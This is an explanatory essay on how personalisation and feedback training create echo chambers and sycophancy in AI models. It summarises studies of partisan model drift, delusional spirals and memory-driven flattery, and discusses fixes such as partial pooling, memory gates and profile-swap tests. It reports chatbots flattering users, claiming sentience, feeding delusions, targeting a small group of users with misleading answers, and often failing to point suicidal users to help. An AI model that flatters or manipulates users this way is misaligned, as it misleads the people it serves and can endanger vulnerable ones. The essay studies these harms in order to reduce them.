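A feedback loop can also occur when nobody changes their mind, because people choose which assistant to use. Törnberg and colleagues studied what happens if people choose by politics and each company trains on its own users' feedback. They draw on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose a system. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accurate results. When participants chose again, 71% returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

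To test how such audiences affect a model, Törnberg's team trained pairs of copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other from an audience that was 90% Republicans. Both copies had the same training questions and candidate answers. The researchers then asked them 160 survey questions that were not used in training and on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five training runs, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience leaned further towards Democratic opinion.

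The direction of the effect is well supported, but the measured size doesn't predict how large it would be in real assistants. No real assistant is known to have an audience as lopsided as 90 to 10, and each synthetic user always preferred the answer most popular in their party. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The researchers also didn't train pairs of copies on the same mix of users, so some of the differences may come from randomness in the training.

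The training also affected subjects it had not covered. The researchers divided the questions into foreign policy, government and media, economic policy, and culture and immigration, then removed one area from the training and tested the models on it. Qwen's copies still chose different answers on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with different wording in the prompt, and kept two-thirds to four-fifths or more of their political gap. Mistral's copies differed in a consistent political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction varied with the subject and the wording. A company could therefore exclude immigration from its feedback data and still change its model's answers on immigration.

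A further test used copies of the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. Raising the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of different answers from 20.6% to 32.9%, with the same questions and mix of users. In a separate comparison, copies that learned only from their own audiences differed on 31.9% of questions, while copies that both learned from the whole population differed on 3.8%. The latter two still saw different random samples of users, so 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much copies of this model differ by chance. Each condition had only one run, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, though a drop this large probably would not disappear.

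### Choosing and training, round after round

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the two steps together, with 5,000 users, four models and 100 rounds. Users have fixed political positions that cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each round, users tend to pick a model near their own position. Each model then moves by the same rule as in Ana's case, except that x is now the average feedback from everyone who chose that model. The main simulation uses η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

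The models moved apart, and their users sorted themselves by politics. Small initial differences largely determined where each model ended up, with a correlation of 0.974 between first and last positions. A model that began slightly to the left attracted slightly more left-leaning users, whose feedback moved it further left. Shuffling the feedback so that each model learned from a random set of users removed most of the separation, and giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect. A stronger pull towards neutral (λ = 0.05) weakened this feedback loop, while users' habit of returning to the same model strengthened it.

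A simplified version shows when the spiral starts. Take two models at +d and −d, and users at exactly +0.4 and −0.4. A user picks the closer model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2αd))

where α measures how strongly people respond to political distance. When d is small, the average position of a model's audience is about 0.4 × αd away from neutral. The models move apart if the audience pulls harder than everything that holds them back:

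η × 0.4αd > (η + λ) × d, which is the same as α > (η + λ) / (0.4η)

With the values in the main simulation, the two models stay apart only if α exceeds 3. At α = 4, the value that Törnberg and colleagues use, they end up about 0.26 on either side of neutral. At α = 2, any early difference fades.

The companion experiment doesn't measure α directly, because the same choices could come from people responding strongly to small differences between models or weakly to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues estimate α at 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 or 4.03, depending on which choice gap they use and how far apart they assume the models seem to users. Only the last estimate is above 3, so their main simulation is close to the most worrying case consistent with the human data. Their search over many settings also found plausible cases on both sides of that threshold. Nobody has shown that users notice and follow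 the particular differences that this kind of training produces.

If the spiral occurs, pooling feedback within one company won't stop it, because that company still learns only from the people who chose it. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that competing firms could share reference data, evaluation standards or independent audits, but they expect firms to resist because each wants to protect its data and please its existing users. A single model that answers Democrats and Republicans differently might keep both groups as customers, but they would then be separated within the same product.

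### What conversations do to opinions

The simulation assumes that people's positions stay fixed, and over a short conversation this seems roughly right. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to discuss one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to put GPS trackers on their children. One group read a statement opposing their view. The other two spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their view. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had the participant's personal details, general opinions and written argument on the topic.

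The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale of agreement, whichever way the opinion moved.

| Group | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating the chatbot changed people's opinions no more than reading a statement did, within the margin of error. The chatbot's position shifted much more than the participants' did, and the average distance between the two sides fell from roughly 3.5 points to 1.7. The chatbot usually moved towards neutral rather than fully adopting the participant's view. The personalised chatbot moved slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper gives its final sample as 259 people, but its three groups add up to 249.

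Participants in both chatbot groups noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much, and they rated the two versions as about equally sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues worry that users who don't notice the chatbot giving way may take its later agreement as independent support for their opinion. Their experiment doesn't test this, since each person had only one conversation, but it does show that one half of the loop, the chatbot moving toward the user's opinion, can happen within minutes and without any change to the chatbot's weights.

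### Becoming surer of being right

People can become more certain of an opinion without changing it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) measured this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read one reply. In the third, they recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants were randomly assigned a reply or chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. They then rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The figures show how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval.

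| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use, but it was still clear. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Changing the tone of the reply or labelling it as AI-written made no significant difference to either rating. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends.

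People also preferred the replies that had this effect on them. They rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the assistant's competence and integrity 6–9% more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described the endorsing assistant as "objective" or "fair". Training an assistant on these people's ratings would push it towards endorsement, and they would be more likely to come back and rate it again.

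This fits the third row of Ana's table better than the second, but the experiments can't confirm this. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their figures therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from people who grew less sure of themselves after criticism. The "dependence" in the title refers to people saying after one session that they wanted to return, rather than how often they later used the assistant. The researchers did not follow anyone through repeated rounds, so they could not see whether conviction keeps growing, levels off or soon fades.

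### Delusional spirals

The longest records of such loops come from people who say that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 19 people, some of them found through a support group. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed AI sentience. All 19 people wrote at least one message that treated the chatbot as sentient.

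The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a Gemini model to check each message for them. The model marked delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It marked 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or the conversation had grand significance, and 21.2% as presenting the chatbot as sentient. In a sample of 560 labels, 78% matched the majority judgement of human readers.

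Some of the patterns look like this feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at a similar point. One user asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". In effect, the user had built a memory profile by hand, and each conversation reinforced the next.

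One participant in these logs died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56% of them.

The logs cannot show how often this happens or what caused it. Moore and colleagues included only people who had reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, with no ordinary users for comparison. People who are already deeply involved may both write romantic messages and talk for longer, without either causing the other. The rate of sycophancy is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives it as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. The count also includes summaries of what the user has just said, which a careful assistant might write too.

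These cases show that a company can pool all its feedback and still have a feedback loop form between the model and one user. GPT-4o and the chatbot that gave way in Jiang's debates each used the same weights for many people, but a user's own messages were part of the model's input and could shift its next answer. The pooled answer of 0 in Ana's example is therefore what the model gives before she starts typing, and a long conversation can still move its answers towards her view.

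### One answer for everyone

Pooling also has a drawback, even where it works. In the example, Ana and Ben get the same answer, which is one point away from each of their views. This result is harder to defend when one side is larger. Suppose 60% of users share Ana's view and 40% share Ben's, with the same η and λ as before.

| How the company trains | Answer | Distance from the 60% | Distance from the 40% |
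|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each side | +0.67 and −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| On everyone's average view | +0.13 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| On the majority's view | +0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Training on the average produces an answer far from what either group prefers. Training on the majority serves most people as well as separate training would, but leaves the rest worse off than any other rule in the table. KTO's default setting tends to favor the majority when raters contradict each other about the same two answers. The admissions chatbot that stops mentioning the Pell Grant has the same problem, which could cost students money.

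An echo chamber can also form around all users at once. If agreement strengthens people's views as in the third row of Ana's table, and the company trains on the average, both groups shift in the majority's direction over 20 rounds, the majority from 1 to 1.13 and the minority from −1 to −0.87. If people instead drift 5% of the way to each answer, the distance between the two groups shrinks from 2 to 0.72. Some would see this as common ground and others as a loss of variety.

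This research doesn't show whether real assistants have either effect. Users' positions never change in Törnberg's simulation, and the experiments with people measured one person at a time, so neither could detect a population coming to think alike. Pooling does make the models themselves more alike, which the researchers count as a success because they were looking for fragmentation.

Representing an answer as a single number also exaggerates the harm of giving users the same answer. On a contested question, an assistant can set out the cases for and against borrowing, and Ana and Ben could both find their view fairly described. On a factual question, distance from the user's view isn't a drawback if the user is wrong. If Ana's town can support only 80 customers a night, an answer closer to 200 serves her worse, even if she likes it more. The argument for different answers is strongest on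 matters of taste and value, and even there it applies more to what the assistant recommends than to what it reports.

Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling feedback leaves open "whose preferences define the shared target", including which groups count, how to combine their conflicting preferences and when to protect a minority from the majority. They argue that companies shouldn't leave these decisions to market share or to whichever users supply the most feedback.

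Feedback can also be partly pooled. In the test on the small Qwen model, the researchers replaced part of each copy's own feedback with feedback from the whole population. With a quarter replaced, the copies differed on 21.3% of questions, down from 31.9%. With half replaced, they differed on 16.9%, and with three-quarters, on 10.0%.

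## Combining shared and personal learning

A company that mixes personal and pooled feedback has to decide how much weight to give each. A fixed mix suits few people, because the company knows far more about someone who has rated 200 answers than about someone who has rated two. Partial pooling sets the mix separately for each user.

### Weighing one person's ratings

Suppose a company wants to estimate how much more Ana likes short answers than long ones. Each of her ratings gives a rough measure, and the company also knows the average for all users. Partial pooling combines the two:

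estimate = w × (average of Ana's ratings) + (1 − w) × (average of all users)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of ratings Ana has given, τ² is the variation in true preferences between users, and σ² is the noise in a single rating, such as a careless click. The weight on her own ratings grows as she gives more of them, faster when people differ a lot and more slowly when single ratings are unreliable. Insurers use the same formula to set a customer's premium from a short record of claims.

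The table uses τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.24. The average user prefers short answers by 0.1 points, and Ana's own ratings average 0.5.

| Ratings from Ana | Weight on her own ratings | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 54 | 90% | 0.46 |

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied this method to 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some people use only part of such a scale, and some give consistently higher scores than others. For each person, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into the score that person would give, then pulled the line towards the average. On ratings held back from the fit, the typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the gain came from treating people separately, but partial pooling was more accurate than separate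 lines for 77.3% of people.

Partial pooling does not by itself keep heavy raters from skewing the shared average. In Raj's method, a person's influence on that average grows roughly in proportion to how many ratings they give. Another standard formula gives a person with n ratings a weight of 1 / (τ² + σ²/n). With the values above, someone with 200 ratings then counts 6.8 times as much as someone with one, instead of 200 times as much, so the formula acts like a softer cap on ratings. Either way, the company has to know which ratings came from the same person.

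### What more ratings cannot fix

Partial pooling reduces noise, but it assumes that a person's ratings are right on average. If Ana rewards flattery every time, her ratings contain little noise, and after 54 of them the estimate depends almost entirely on her ratings. More ratings make the company more certain of what she likes, but they don't show whether it is good for her.

The shared average can also be biased. Suppose the average user rates flattering answers 0.3 points higher than frank ones, while Ben rates them 0.5 points lower. Before Ben has rated anything, the company's estimate of his preference is +0.3, so he gets flattery. He still gets it after two ratings, when the estimate is +0.1. The estimate reaches −0.1 only after six ratings. Most users rarely rate anything, so their estimates would stay close to +0.3. With partial pooling, frequent raters can therefore get flattery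 because they rate it highly themselves, and everyone else can get it because the average user does.

### Shared features with personal weights

Length is easy to measure, but people often can't explain why they prefer one answer to another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn the reasons from their choices. The paper begins with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, and choosing at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A company can do better only by choosing the answer based on who is asking.

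Their reward model computes

r(answer, user) = w₁ × f₁(answer) + w₂ × f₂(answer) + … + w_d × f_d(answer)

The features f are numbers that describe an answer, and the reward model learns them from many people's comparisons. The weights w measure how much one user values each feature. The company freezes the features after training, so when a new user ranks a few pairs of answers, it fits only that person's weights. With 32 features, it stores 32 numbers per person, compared with about 4 million for the user adapter described earlier. The company can then have the shared model write several answers and show each user the one that scores highest under their weights.

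Barreto and colleagues tested the design on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 traits, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. From ten comparisons per person, it predicted the choices of 500 new users about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons as text. Personalising only the last layer of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, which suggests that the model needs ratings labelled by user while it learns the features. The simulated users suited the design well, because their tastes were themselves a weighted sum of features. The study included no individual real users, but it also used other reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. In most of those tests, the design matched or beat reward models without it.

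They also proved that with a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error never reaches zero, however many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. This is another reason to limit how much heavy raters contribute, even for a company that plans to personalise.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a similar structure. Each user's weights start from a shared set learned from many people, and a little feedback then adapts them to that user. The shared starting point corresponds to the average in partial pooling.

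The system can still learn that a user likes praise. Barreto and colleagues note that a company could add its own features for qualities such as factuality. Suppose a frank answer to Ana scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for praise, while a flattering one scores 0 and 1. If the company gives accuracy a weight of 2 for everybody and Ana's weight on praise is 3, the flattering answer still scores higher, 3 to 2. The company would therefore also have to limit the weight on praise, and it would need a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from users' approval.

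### When can a company learn what each user wants?

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies this question for models with shared features and personal weights. It measures regret, which is how much less a user likes the recommended answer than the best one available, added up over all rounds of feedback.

Kang's condition is that users' weights must together cover every combination of features that could change which answer is best. If everyone who likes short answers likes informal ones to exactly the same degree, their choices reveal only the combination. The system can then confuse the two features without making a wrong prediction. To tell them apart, it needs some users who want short, formal answers.

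When the condition holds, a simple method that always uses its current best estimate has a limited total error (regret), no matter how long it runs. When the condition fails, total regret keeps growing, by Kang's theorem, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. For ratings collected in advance, each halving of the allowed error requires only a fixed number of extra ratings.

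These results assume that each user's best answer beats the next best by a fixed margin. This seems to leave little room for the condition to fail, because two models that give every answer nearly the same score for every user would then recommend the same answers. The proof that diversity is necessary may therefore apply to few cases under its own assumptions. Kang's simulation used ten users whose tastes met the condition, and errors faded after an early phase, but it didn't test a case where the condition failed. Kang also cites evidence that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones.

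The broader point about variety is still plausible, since a company whose users mostly share one political outlook may find it hard to separate their politics from their other tastes. But efficient learning means finding out what users prefer, so a company with ideal data would discover Ana's taste for flattery as quickly as her taste for short answers.

### Which lessons belong where

These methods estimate preferences, but some feedback corrects mistakes. Suppose the assistant gives Ana a spreadsheet formula that adds up the wrong column. The formula would be wrong for anyone, so the correction belongs in the shared model, not just in Ana's profile. Complaints from many users can also reveal a common error sooner than one person's can. Since users can be wrong, the company should use complaints to decide what to check, then run the formula to see whether it is correct, however many people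 liked it. A correction that applies only to Ana, such as that her financial year starts in July, belongs in her profile.

An assistant should mostly learn format and tone from the individual user. People differ about them, as in the 51% example, and a wrong guess does little harm because Ana can ask for a longer reply. The main danger is that a change of form also changes the content. A short answer about her loan might leave out the warning that she could lose her house. The assistant should therefore decide what the answer must contain before adjusting its length and tone to her preferences.

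Neither kind of learning should determine the answers to factual questions. The number of customers a bakery can expect depends on the town, and neither Ana's ratings nor a million other people's are evidence about it. A company has to get such answers from sources, tests or experts. Neither kind of learning should settle contested questions either, because there may be no agreed answer to check. Personal learning tends to repeat each side's own view, and pooled learning can give everyone the majority's. An assistant can instead present the same evidence and arguments to all users, and adapt only the examples and the level of detail.

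An assistant can adapt to a user and still get the facts right. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can use technical terms and skip the basics. But if she prefers treatment A and the patient's results support treatment B, her profession shouldn't change the recommendation. A patient's allergy can change it, because the allergy is evidence about which treatment is right. The useful distinction is between memories that bear on the answer and memories that only show what the user believes, wants or does for a living.

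A company that divides lessons this way also has to decide which questions count as contested, which gives it considerable power. Users who distrust the company's judgment might reasonably prefer an assistant that follows their own. But letting user ratings decide gives the power to whoever rates most, which few users would deliberately choose.

### Leaving the profile out

This safeguard addresses flattery that comes from the assistant's memory of the user. In Meta's experiment, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants filter profiles, summarise them differently or leave them out when a task calls for correction.

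Removing false memories would not be enough. Ning and colleagues selected test questions for which the stored memories were accurate and relevant, and found that adding the memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 75 questions, 14 of which changed from right to wrong, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Pulipaka and colleagues identify three kinds of memory that invite agreement: strong beliefs, an identity that the user wants affirmed, and claimed expertise. A filter that looks only for mistaken beliefs would miss an accurate memory that the user is a cardiologist.

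Leaving out every memory is too crude, because some questions can't be answered well without the user's memories. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, built a gate that uses a model to classify each memory and the question, then keeps, rewrites or drops the memory. A rewritten memory might include a note that it records the user's belief, not an established fact. They tested the gate with four small open models on *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which includes some such questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the gate and 13.5% with no memories.

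The gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, although the reduction for one model was not statistically significant based on one of the three AI judges' ratings. It reduced sycophancy much less when a memory directly contradicted evidence in the prompt, and three of the models still answered those questions sycophantically at least 80% of the time. The gate also had no clear advantage over rewriting every memory, and the researchers judged only 250 questions per setting. A gate is therefore only a partial remedy. It also doesn't address the effect of the conversation itself, which raised agreement in Meta's experiment even without a profile.

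Ning and colleagues describe a system that does more than gate memories. For each memory, it generates tasks in which the memory could mislead the system, determines what the memory may influence in the current task, and checks that each main part of the answer has a suitable source. They report consistent improvements on three benchmarks. The method requires extra processing for every answer, so a company might use it only for questions about health, money or disputed facts.

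### Raters other than the user

A user who holds a mistaken belief may reward an answer for sharing it. A company can address this risk by having outside raters judge whether an answer is correct or should have challenged the user. The evidence for this is indirect, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment's annotators did not, but the two groups differed in many ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting representative raters and checking the data before training, so that it doesn't mostly reward agreement in cases where the user should be corrected.

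Outside raters are much less useful for judging whether an answer suits a particular person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about personalised answers. Reward models trained to predict human ratings of such answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The paper argues that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it. A company could let users rate tone and format while other people check the substance.

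### Swapping profiles

A company can test whether personalisation changes factual answers by asking the same question with different profiles. Suppose it gives the assistant a bakery's rent, wages and profit per customer and asks how many customers the business needs to break even. The number should be the same with Ana's profile, a stranger's profile or no profile, though the wording may differ.

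Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared a person's own profile with a stranger's. *MemSyco-Bench* used a simpler version, asking factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. With the memory, the rate of sycophantic answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. These studies show that the test can reveal a problem, but not that companies that run it produce better assistants.

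The test also works for a shared model that has learned to flatter certain users, if the swap includes the cues the model responds to. Those cues may be in how a person writes, so testers would have to vary the messages as well as the profiles. They also need questions whose correct answers don't depend on the user, since an assistant that changes its medical advice after someone adds an allergy to the profile is working properly.

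### Results for the worst-served users

Averages can hide harm to a few people, as when a model learned to mislead the 2% of users whose approval it could win that way. They can also make an improvement look more widespread than it is. When Raj measured how well the adjusted scores explained people's choices between answers, the fit improved by 5.7% on average but hardly changed for the median pair of answers. Most of the gain came from a minority of people with unusual ratings.

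A company could therefore report how often the worst-served 2% of users get a harmful answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with ten chats each, both models gave harmful answers in 1% of chats. With the model that targeted 2% of users, the worst-served 200 people would get harmful answers in about half their chats. With the model that spread the harm evenly, the figure would still be about 12%, because some people would get more harmful answers than others by chance.

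The company can remove most of the effect of luck by splitting each person's chats in two, using the first half to pick the 200 worst-served people and the second half to measure the harm. The targeting model would then score about 48% and the other about 1%. Both figures depend on the company being able to recognise a harmful answer.

Such reports help with the problem of heavy raters as well as targeting, because they can show whether people who never rate are getting worse answers. They require grouping chats by person, but a random code for each person would be enough. The argument for reporting these figures is that averages are known to miss such problems. No study covered here tested whether reporting them leads a company to train better models.

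### Letting users correct what the system inferred

A memory system can misread someone, for example by recording a friend's diet as the user's own. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people can correct such inferences. A language model first identified ten traits that might explain people's choices in a subject, such as emotional depth in films. About 450 people then made 20 choices between moral dilemmas, and another 450 or so chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred about them, for example that they love films with a lot of action. They could keep each inference, remove it, or move it along a five-step scale.

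The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the system's accuracy in predicting other choices by the same person.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (no reliable change) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. Participants preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every case, including the one where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. A company therefore can't treat users' satisfaction with a profile as proof that it is accurate.

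This safeguard helps correct mistaken inferences, but it doesn't prevent flattery. If the system correctly infers that Ana loves encouragement, she may well confirm it. A readable list of traits also captures only some of the differences between answers. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to chatbot answers, 15 named traits captured about 6% of the variation in how the underlying model represented those answers. Showing users their profiles is still worthwhile, because they are the best judges of facts about their own lives.

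### Undoing a lesson

Safeguards will miss some problems, so it matters how easily a company can reverse what an assistant has learned.

| What the company stored | How it can undo a bad lesson | Whose answers change | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory profile | Correct or delete the note | That user's | Old chats from which the system could write the note again |
| User adapter | Delete it, or retrain it without the bad examples | That user's | Nothing in the adapter, but deletion also removes its useful lessons |
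| Personal weights on shared features | Reset them to the average | That user's | Any bias in the features or the average |
| Shared weights | Restore an earlier version, or retrain | Everyone's | The habit in later models that learned from the old one's answers |

A memory profile is the easiest to repair because a person can find the sentence that is wrong. Correcting a belief in conversation can also work, since the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested readily updated when a user changed their mind. But the user has to admit the mistake, and someone who enjoys the assistant's agreement may never have a reason to.

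A company can delete an adapter just as quickly, but it can't pick out the numbers that encode one bad habit. To keep the rest of what the adapter learned, the company would have to find the feedback that taught the habit and train again without it. If the company has also used Ana's chats or ratings in a pooled update to the shared model, deleting her profile or adapter doesn't undo that update.

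Changing the shared model back affects everyone and discards whatever the update improved. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier weights in about a day because it had caught the problem quickly and still had a recent version to return to. A habit that has lasted through several versions is harder to remove, and the goblin habit continued after the personality that started it was gone. Retraining without the suspect feedback is slower and more expensive, and the company first has to know which feedback to remove.

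The designs that are easiest to undo often make problems hardest to notice. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, millions of people could compare its responses, and OpenAI had only one model to fix. If a million separate profiles each encourage their user a little too much, each profile is easy to correct, but the people best placed to notice are the users receiving the encouragement, who may not see it as a problem.
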